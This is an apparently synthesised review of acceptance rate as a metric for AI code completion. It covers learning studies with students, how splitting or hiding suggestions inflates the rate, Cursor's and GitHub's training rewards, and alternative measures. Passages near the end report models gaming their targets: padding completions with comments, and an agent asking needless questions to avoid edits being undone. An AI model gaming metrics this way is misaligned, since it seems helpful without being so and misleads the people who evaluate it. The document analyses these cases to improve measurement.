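Qiao and colleagues tested understanding after students had used Copilot itself. Fifteen graduate students answered eight questions about a web application's code after adding a feature without Copilot, and eight more after adding one with it. One question was how the program would behave if a certain block were removed. The students completed much more with Copilot, but their comprehension scores did not improve detectably (p = 0.59), even though practice alone could be expected to raise them somewhat. With only 15 students, the study could have missed a moderate change in either direction.

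After writing code, students who understood it better went back to look at it 4.7 times as often as students who understood it less (p = 0.001). Looking back may have helped them understand the code, or their better understanding may have helped them know what was worth checking.

### What students report and what exams show

Much of the evidence about learning in ordinary courses comes from students' own reports, which need to be kept separate from test results. Novices in the laboratory often thought they understood more than they did. In the Trio experiment, however, people without AI reported learning more and also scored higher on the quiz. Some AI users said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding.

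*Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes* (Vadaparty, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a first programming course at the University of California San Diego whose teachers built it around Copilot but kept Copilot out of most exam questions. On the final exam, 535 students answered questions that researchers had earlier given to students at universities in several countries. They scored close to the earlier averages on following what a program did. On a question that asked them to describe the purpose of some code in plain English, they did 11% better, perhaps because writing prompts had given them practice.

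The result is reassuring about students' ability to read code, but the comparison has no control group, and students at this university may be stronger or weaker than the international average. The benchmark questions also didn't test writing programs, which the course deliberately emphasized less.

The students were less comfortable. When asked an open question at the end of the course, 42% said Copilot was helpful, but 25% felt they relied on it too much and 14% thought it was hindering their learning. One student who was doing well in the course admitted having little confidence in coding without Copilot. Vadaparty and colleagues suggest that students worried partly because they had to take exams without the tool, and partly because almost half the class believed professionals rarely or only sometimes use such tools. These answers don't measure how much any student had learned.

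Project grades were an even weaker measure of understanding. Students with earlier programming experience scored 3.2 points higher on exams but only 0.6 points higher on projects done with Copilot, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers welcome the smaller gaps between groups of students on projects, and Copilot may have let less experienced students build things they could not have built before. But most project grades were near the top of the scale, so teachers could not learn much from them about who understood their code.

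*Commenting with Copilot* (Giacaman, Terragni and colleagues, 2026) analysed an even more extreme case, an exercise that 1,161 University of Auckland students completed over four years. Students saw a picture of a short Java program and had to reproduce its behaviour by writing only comments, from which Copilot generated the code. They could try as often as they liked, and 99.3% of the submissions eventually passed every test, so the pass rate cannot distinguish between students. The comments are more informative, since 77% stated what the code should do and 21% described how to do it, usually when the logic had several steps.

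In their written reflections, about half the students warned that relying too much on AI can weaken learning, while only 6% said that people can learn by practising with AI. The assignment had asked them to discuss the tool's dangers, which probably encouraged the warnings. Giacaman and colleagues did not separately test whether the exercise taught students anything.

Researchers sometimes also infer trust from acceptance. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71 advanced students instead, because accepting code is a behaviour rather than an attitude and because students often get code through chat. After a lecture on Copilot, 49% said their trust had risen and 17% said it had fallen. After a ten-day project in a large existing program, 39% said it had risen since the project began and 37% said it had fallen.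 More than a third remarked that Copilot needs a competent programmer to do what it can't. Students may come to trust the tool less as they learn what it gets wrong, but the study did not measure whether they accepted less code or understood more.

Studies of whole courses also vary in quality. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) rates several of the course studies it includes at high or critical risk of bias. In some of them, students could use AI during the exam, so the results don't measure what they could do without it.

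### Acceptance and understanding in the same students

No study covered here records how often each student accepts suggestions and then tests how well the same student understands the code. Hutchison and colleagues come closest with Clover. Students failed one of their attention checks if they accepted a bad line, so the checks measure whether students notice errors as they work. This is related to understanding, but the study did not separately test what students could explain or write afterwards. Qiao and colleagues did test understanding, but they connect it with going back to look at code after writing it, rather than with accepting suggestions.

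The Trio experiment suggests that the correlation between accepting code and understanding it might be weak, if someone measured it. The people who asked only about concepts took little or no code from the assistant and did well. Of those who took nearly all their code from it, two did very well and four did badly. A high acceptance rate might still be a warning sign in a large class if most students who accept a lot never go back to the code, but a teacher could not use the rate to judge one student's understanding.

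### Do students still need to write the code?

Some educators would say that these tests measure the wrong skill. If AI writes most code, students may need to learn to describe a problem, divide it into parts and check the result more than they need to learn to type out a loop. Vadaparty and colleagues based their course on this view, and Giacaman and colleagues want specification and verification to become central goals of teaching. A student who accepts nearly every suggestion could then be using the tool as the course intends.

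Novices can also learn by reading generated code. Learners who used Codex sometimes changed a value to see what happened, or compared its code with their own to find a mistake. One said that someone who didn't know how to write a piece of code could study what Codex produced. Kazemitabaar and colleagues compare this to an established teaching method in which beginners use a working program, then modify it, and later create their own. Teachers may be able to encourage such habits. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), a randomised trial in a first programming course, found that brief instruction led students to write prompts more directed at learning.

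This is a good argument against treating unaided typing as the only goal, and a course that accepts it should test different skills. But it doesn't account for the Trio result. Shen and Tamkin deliberately left code writing out of their quiz and tested concepts, code reading and debugging, the skills people need to supervise AI. Participants with the assistant still did worse, and the gap was largest on debugging.

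## What goes wrong when acceptance rate becomes the target, and what can be measured instead?

Acceptance rate is least reliable when somebody is trying to raise it. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) warns that it is subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people use it as a target. The company that makes a completion tool controls the length and timing of its suggestions, so it can raise the rate without giving programmers any more useful code.

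### Splitting suggestions

Ziegler and colleagues give the example of a tool that cuts each suggestion in half and offers the two halves one after the other. Suppose the original tool shows 100 suggestions and a programmer accepts 27. After the change, the programmer sees 100 first halves, accepts the same 27, and then accepts the 27 second halves that follow. The tool has now shown 127 suggestions and the programmer has accepted 54, so the acceptance rate has risen from 27% to 43%, even though the code is the same and the programmer pressed Tab twice as often.

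If a tool with an acceptance rate of a cuts its suggestions into k pieces, the same reasoning gives

new rate = k × a ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × a)

If each suggestion is split into three pieces, the 27% acceptance rate becomes 53%, and with ten pieces it becomes 79%. The formula assumes that the programmer accepts every piece of a suggestion they would have accepted whole, and rejects the first piece of every other suggestion. The real increase could be larger, because the first half of a flawed suggestion is often fine.

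Counting characters instead of suggestions doesn't solve the problem. If every suggestion is 60 characters long, the original tool shows 6,000 characters and the programmer accepts 1,620 of them, or 27%. After the split, the programmer sees only the first 30 characters of each rejected suggestion, so the tool shows 3,810 characters. The programmer still accepts 1,620, which is now 43%. Of these figures, only the unchanged total of 1,620 shows that nothing has improved.

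### Hiding the less likely ones

A tool can also raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. Suppose 60 out of 100 suggestions have a 10% chance of being accepted and the other 40 have a 50% chance. If the tool shows them all, the programmer accepts, on average, 6 of the first kind and 20 of the second, a rate of 26%. If the tool shows only the second kind, the rate rises to 50%, but the programmer accepts 20 suggestions instead of 26.

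The obvious reply is that losing six useful suggestions may be a fair price for avoiding 54 useless interruptions. Whether it is depends on how much time each suggestion costs and saves. Mozannar and colleagues work out the break-even point, which in simplified form is

lowest chance of acceptance worth showing = C ÷ S

Here C is the time it takes to check a suggestion, plus any time spent waiting for it, and S is the time an accepted suggestion saves after any editing. If checking takes 5 seconds and an accepted suggestion saves 30, the break-even chance is 17%. The 60 unlikely suggestions would then take 300 seconds to check and save 180, so hiding them saves the programmer two minutes. If an accepted suggestion saves 90 seconds instead, the break-even chance is under 6%. The same 60 suggestions would still take 300 seconds to check but would save 540, so hiding them wastes four minutes.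 In both cases, hiding them raises the acceptance rate from 26% to 50%.

Mozannar and colleagues could not apply this rule directly, because telemetry doesn't record these times. Their best prediction of checking time explained only 13% of its variation, so they predicted whether the programmer would accept the suggestion instead. That would be a reasonable substitute if all accepted suggestions saved about the same amount of time, but they don't. A closing bracket is very likely to be accepted and saves almost nothing, while a 40-line function may be worth showing even if it is right only one time in ten.

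The overall acceptance rate can also rise while a tool gets worse for some users. Ziegler and colleagues warn that tuning a tool to raise this one figure may bias it towards the most popular programming languages, editors and places. Suppose 90% of suggestions are in Python and 10% are in a rarer language. A new model that raises acceptance from 30% to 33% in Python but lowers it from 20% to 5% in the rarer language would still raise the overall rate from 29% to about 30%. Ziegler and colleagues recommend checking each group separately and not releasing changes that make some groups worse off. Beginners could easily be one of the groups made worse off, since they probably receive a small share of any professional tool's suggestions.

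### Filters that predict acceptance

Mozannar and colleagues built their filter using two weeks of Copilot telemetry from 535 people programming in Python at Microsoft. They trained a model to predict which suggestions these people would accept, then tested it on data not used in training, in which users had accepted 22.5% of suggestions. A conservative version of the filter could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, of which users had rejected 94.7%. A more aggressive version could have hidden 52.9%, of which users had rejected 91.3%.

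The researchers calculate that the bolder filter would have raised the acceptance rate to 45.6%, which they expect to be an overestimate. Their own figures give about 38%. Out of every 100 suggestions, the filter would have hidden 52.9, including 4.6 that users had accepted, leaving 17.9 acceptances among 47.1 suggestions. The higher rate doesn't show that the filter would have removed about a fifth of the suggestions that users had accepted. The cautious version would have removed about 6% of them.

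Mozannar and colleagues also tested using predicted acceptance to choose which suggestion to show. For 164 short Python problems with known correct solutions, a model selected how much of the solution to offer, from the first token (a word or fragment of one) to the whole solution. Since every solution was correct, offering all of it would usually have been most helpful. When the model was given only the problem description, the lengths it selected were spread evenly. When it was also given the first line or more of the solution, it often selected very little. For over 60 problems it selected no more than the first fifth of the remaining solution, and for at least 40 it selected a single token.

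This is the splitting problem again, although nobody designed the model to split anything. A short piece of code contains fewer things to object to, so it is more likely to be accepted. The researchers caution that their model was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may have been short, so its bias toward short code might be weaker if it were trained on other data.

More recent filters rely heavily on information about the developer rather than the code. Jiang and colleagues used a large technology company's logs to build a model that predicted with 97.3% accuracy whether developers would accept a suggestion. Its accuracy was 92.2% when the test contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions. On that balanced test, the published comparisons imply an accuracy of about 49% for a large language model asked to make the same prediction, which is no better than chance, and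 38% for the filter the company was already using.

The model's accuracy is impressive, but none of its 12 inputs describes the suggestion itself. They cover the recent history of the developer and the project, and the version of the editor. A filter like this would tend to hide even a perfect suggestion from a developer who had rejected the last few dozen. The developer might want that, but it could also keep them from finding out that the tool had improved. Jiang and colleagues tested the model on past logs, so they could not observe how developers would respond to it.

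Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, tested a filter on live users at a research centre in Saint Petersburg. The filter decides whether to request a suggestion from signals such as typing speed, pauses and recent acceptances, without using the code itself. Before it was switched on, developers accepted 427 of 2,319 suggestions, or 18.4%. Afterwards, the filter blocked 768 of 2,190 requests, and developers accepted 486 of the remaining 1,422, or 34.2%.

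Here the number of acceptances rose as well as the rate, which looks better than the hiding example. But removing suggestions can't by itself explain the whole increase in the rate. If developers had kept accepting 18.4% of what the tool could offer, even a perfect filter that removed only suggestions they would have rejected would have raised the rate to only about 28%. Perhaps developers paid more attention to suggestions once they saw fewer, or perhaps they were doing easier work. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because only nine developers used the tool regularly and it compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups.

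### Training on acceptance at Cursor and GitHub

The makers of the code editor Cursor have gone a step further and used acceptances to train the model itself. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how they did it with reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model so that actions which earn a high reward become more common. In their simplified example, the model earns 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects one, and gets nothing if it stays silent. For a suggestion with a chance p of acceptance, the expected reward is

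0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model therefore earns the most reward by showing every suggestion with more than a 25% chance of acceptance, even when this lowers the acceptance rate. If the rate is 50%, for example, showing suggestions with a 30% chance would lower it but still earn a small reward on average. This limits how far the model can gain by withholding useful code to raise the acceptance rate.

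The simplified reward doesn't prevent suggestions from being split, since two accepted halves would earn 1.5 while the whole suggestion would earn 0.75. Jackson and colleagues say their actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the suggestion's size, which presumably removes some of the incentive to split.

The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate, so they accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). This is an improvement if the accepted suggestions are as long and as good as the old ones, but the announcement includes no figures on length or quality.

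GitHub has published similar figures for Copilot's next edit suggestions. The first two columns of figures below compare each 2025 release with the version it replaced. The last column multiplies them to estimate the change in the number of accepted suggestions, assuming that GitHub's percentages are relative changes.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (estimate) |
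|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The November release had the highest acceptance rate and the April release the lowest, but developers used the most suggestions in April and the fewest in November. This doesn't mean the later releases were mistakes. GitHub made the May version less eager because developers had complained about too many suggestions, and developers hid suggestions less often after every release. But other developers asked for a more assertive tool, and GitHub concludes that there is no universal preference. No single figure in the table can show which release was better for programmers.

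GitHub's engineers write that they optimised ordinary completions in the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, and later realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. They now also train and test for the number of characters that users accept and keep. Their 2025 model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%, so the higher acceptance rate did not come from cutting suggestions into smaller pieces.

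The new target also caused trouble, because an early version of the model learned to pad its completions with comments, which added characters without helping anyone. The engineers call this reward hacking, meaning that a model scores well without doing what its trainers wanted. They responded by penalising unnecessary comments. They now combine several checks, including build and test results for the completed code, ratings by a separate language model, and trials with GitHub's own developers.

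In its guide to measuring a Copilot rollout, GitHub still tells managers that acceptance rate reflects relevance and trust, which it calls "key indicators of value and user satisfaction."

### Four replacements for teams

The main alternatives respond differently to splitting and hiding.

| Measure | Formula | If the tool splits suggestions | If it hides unlikely ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | accepted ÷ shown | Rises | Rises |
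| Strong acceptance rate | accepted and mostly kept ÷ shown | Rises | Rises |
| Retained characters | accepted characters still in the file after a set time, per developer | Stays the same | Falls |
| Share of code from the tool | characters inserted by completion ÷ all characters written | Stays the same | Falls |
| Team output | pull requests merged ÷ developers, per month | Changes only if developers get more or less done | Changes only if developers get more or less done |

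Strong acceptance is the smallest change from current practice. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* defines a suggestion as strongly accepted if the user accepts it, doesn't delete it, edits less than half of it, and leaves its critical parts unchanged. In Ansible, a language for automating server work, the critical part is the name of the module, which determines what a task does. Users accepted 40,938 of 62,099 suggestions, or 65.9%. They later deleted 7,436 of the accepted suggestions, heavily edited 2,713 and changed the module in another 306, so the strong acceptance rate was 49.1%.

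Both rates are far above Copilot's, but Lightspeed makes a suggestion only after the user describes the task and presses Enter. That is close to asking for help, and in the RealHumanEval experiment people were much more likely to accept suggestions they had asked for.

The conditions exclude some useful suggestions. Users changed the module name in 1,710 cases, but 346 of those changes only replaced the full name with an equivalent shorter form. In at least 211 others, users reorganised the code around the suggestion, which was incomplete but not necessarily wrong. The measure counts all of these as rejections, but it counts a suggestion with a fault that nobody notices as strongly accepted. To apply the measure to other languages, such as Python or Java, somebody would also have to decide which parts of a suggestion are critical, which is much harder than finding a module name.

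The number of retained characters is a better target, because splitting suggestions doesn't raise it and hiding useful ones lowers it. But longer code scores higher, so GitHub's comment-writing model would have done well, and so would a tool that repeated the same ten lines in five places instead of writing one function. Code that a programmer uses as a template and then replaces doesn't count, even if it saved an hour of thought. Unnoticed errors still count in full. The result also depends on how long code must stay in place to count, since programmers alter much of what they accept within minutes.

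One alternative to acceptance rate is the share of a programmer's code that the tool writes. Semenkin, Bibaev and colleagues (2024), in *Full Line Code Completion*, used this measure to test a JetBrains tool that runs on the user's own computer and completes whole lines. Among Python users, the share was 1.3 times as high for those who had the new tool as for those with only standard completion. This is more informative than a rise in acceptance rate because it shows that completion supplied more of the code people wrote.

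The share of code characters that come from completion doesn't show whether developers finished sooner. If a developer types 1,000 characters and completion adds another 1,000, the share is 50%. If completion then adds 1,000 characters of needless checks, the share rises to 67% and the program gets worse. The measure also becomes less useful as agents write more of the code, because once a tool writes nearly all of it, the share is close to 100% whether the code is excellent or terrible.

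Team outcomes come closest to what an employer wants, but they are the hardest to connect to the tool. A team can merge more pull requests by dividing each change into smaller ones, or merge them faster by reviewing them less carefully. Counting faults found after release would help detect careless reviews, although faults can take months to appear. A team's output may also rise because it hired someone good or finished a difficult project. Organisations with enough teams could separate the tool's effect from these other causes by randomly choosing which teams get a new version first.

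### What GitHub reports in 2026

GitHub's current reports cover much more than acceptance. The main dashboard still shows how many completions were suggested and accepted, and the acceptance rate, but it also shows the number of active users and the share who have tried an agent. A second dashboard counts lines of code added and deleted, and separates changes users made through completions and chat from changes agents made directly. A third, which GitHub calls the impact dashboard, covers pull requests.

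The impact dashboard groups people by how they use Copilot. Phase 1 users work with completions or let an agent edit files in their editor. Phase 2 users rely on one of GitHub's other agent tools, such as the command-line version, and phase 3 users rely on several. Use on just two days in the past 28 is enough to qualify. Everyone else is a "passive" user, including people who chat with Copilot every day but never let it change a file. An "adoption multiplier" compares the three phases with passive users on how many pull requests they merge per month and how long each one takes to merge.

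This is a step towards measuring outcomes, but the multiplier probably exaggerates Copilot's effect. Full-time programmers will tend to use Copilot more and open more pull requests than a manager who has a Copilot license but rarely writes code, whether or not Copilot helps. The manager will be counted as a passive user. Heilman and colleagues avoided much of this problem at Microsoft by comparing each engineer's weeks of heavy use with that engineer's other weeks. A company could do the same by combining GitHub's reports on individual users with its own pull request records.

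The counting rules are also still changing. Until mid-2026, the reports always showed zero lines suggested by Copilot's command-line tool, according to GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026). Two updates to the tool fixed this and stopped it from counting the same edit twice, but between them it may have slightly undercounted the code it generated. A manager comparing this autumn with last spring could therefore see a large increase in suggested code caused only by a software update.

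### What does "accepted" mean for a coding agent?

When an agent edits whole files, there may be no acceptances to count. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* explains that agents often change several files in turn without the user explicitly approving each edit, so they don't follow a "suggest then accept" flow. In its sample record, an agent made 345 edits, adding 2,342 lines and deleting 947, with zero acceptances.

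An acceptance rate calculated from these fields is meaningless. Suppose a developer accepts 30 of 100 inline suggestions and also uses the agent in the sample record. Dividing all acceptances by all the code Copilot generated gives 30 ÷ 445, or about 7%, although the agent's edits went straight into the files. Dividing lines added by lines suggested gives a rate that is far too high. In the sample, the agent's chat window suggested 86 lines, but chat and direct edits together added 2,347, which gives a rate of more than 2,700%. GitHub avoids both errors by keeping the official completion rate separate from agent edits, but it has no equivalent rate for agents.

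Acceptance rate can be defined in several ways, which can give very different figures for the same work. For example, an agent might change 40 lines in each of ten files. The developer then undoes the changes to two files, rewrites 80 lines in the others, and merges the result.

| What counts as accepted | Rate |
|---|---|
| An explicit accept action, as in GitHub's sample record | 0% |
| Lines that survive unaltered until the merge | 60% |
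| Files in which the developer kept any changes | 80% |
| Tasks that end in a merged pull request | 100% |

The line-based figure is closest to persistence and best indicates how much rework the developer did. The task-based figure best indicates whether the agent was useful, but it counts a flawless change the same as one that took a day to repair. Neither shows whether the merged code was correct or whether anyone read it. A developer who merges everything unread would score 100% by every definition except the first.

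Dividing GitHub's daily counts of pull requests merged and created by its cloud agent doesn't give a reliable task-based rate, because a pull request can be created on one day and merged on another. Suppose the agent creates ten on Friday and the team merges eight of them on Monday. The rate for Friday is 0%, and if the agent creates only four new ones on Monday, the rate for Monday is 200%. A meaningful rate has to follow the same pull requests from start to finish and allow enough time for slow reviews.

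Targets based on persistence can go wrong with agents as well. Cursor retrains its agent, Composer, on signals from real use, according to a summary on daily.dev. One update made the agent's edits persist 2.28% more often and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. But during training, models also learned to ask unnecessary questions instead of editing, which avoided bad scores because there were no edits to undo. This is another form of the hiding problem, and a similar remedy is to count how many tasks the agent completes as well as how many of its edits survive.

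### Measures for learners

None of the measures that teams could use instead of acceptance rate would help much in a first programming course. A student who pastes in a perfect program without reading it would score high on retained characters and on the share of code from the tool, and would have a finished assignment. Teachers need measures that separate what the student can do from what the tool did.

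The most direct is a test without AI. If students take one before and one after a unit, the gain is

learning gain = unaided score afterwards − unaided score before

Comparing this gain between students randomly assigned to work with or without the tool shows how the tool affected learning. The test should include reading code and finding bugs as well as writing programs, since Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap on debugging. The test doesn't measure skill in working with AI, so a course that values that skill also needs a supervised task with the tool. A single end-of-term score shows little about which habits helped or harmed a particular student.

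Asking students to explain code they accepted is closer to the moment of use. A teacher could choose a few accepted passages from each student's program and calculate

explanation rate = passages explained correctly ÷ passages asked about

General questions such as "What does this loop do?" invite vague answers. Specific questions work better, such as what the program would print for an empty list or what would happen if a certain line were missing. Students have to answer in person or under supervision, because an assistant can write the explanation as easily as the code. Some students understand more than they can put into words, and marking takes time. Students who expect questions will also read suggestions more carefully, which is welcome to teachers but a problem for researchers, because the rate may then overstate what students normally understand.

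The third option measures judgement, using the share of good suggestions a student accepts (a) and the share of bad ones (b). Suppose two students each see 20 good suggestions and 20 bad ones. The first accepts 18 good and 2 bad, so a is 90% and b is 10%. The second accepts 10 of each, so a and b are both 50%. Both students accept 20 of the 40 suggestions, but the first can tell good code from bad, while the second does no better than guessing.

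A teacher needs both numbers, because a student who rejects every suggestion has a perfect b of 0%. A low a doesn't necessarily show poor judgement, since some students reject good suggestions to practise writing the code themselves. A high b is a clearer warning, but a student may accept a bad line and fix it after running the program, so it helps to check the code again when the student hands it in.

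To find a and b, someone has to grade the suggestions afterwards or plant bad ones, as Hutchison and colleagues did with Clover's attention checks. Planting is becoming more necessary as models improve. The planted errors should resemble the ones real tools make, or students will learn to spot the fakes, and there have to be many of them. With 20 bad suggestions, the margin of error for a student who accepts half is about 22 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to identify a student who accepts nearly everything, but not to rank a class.
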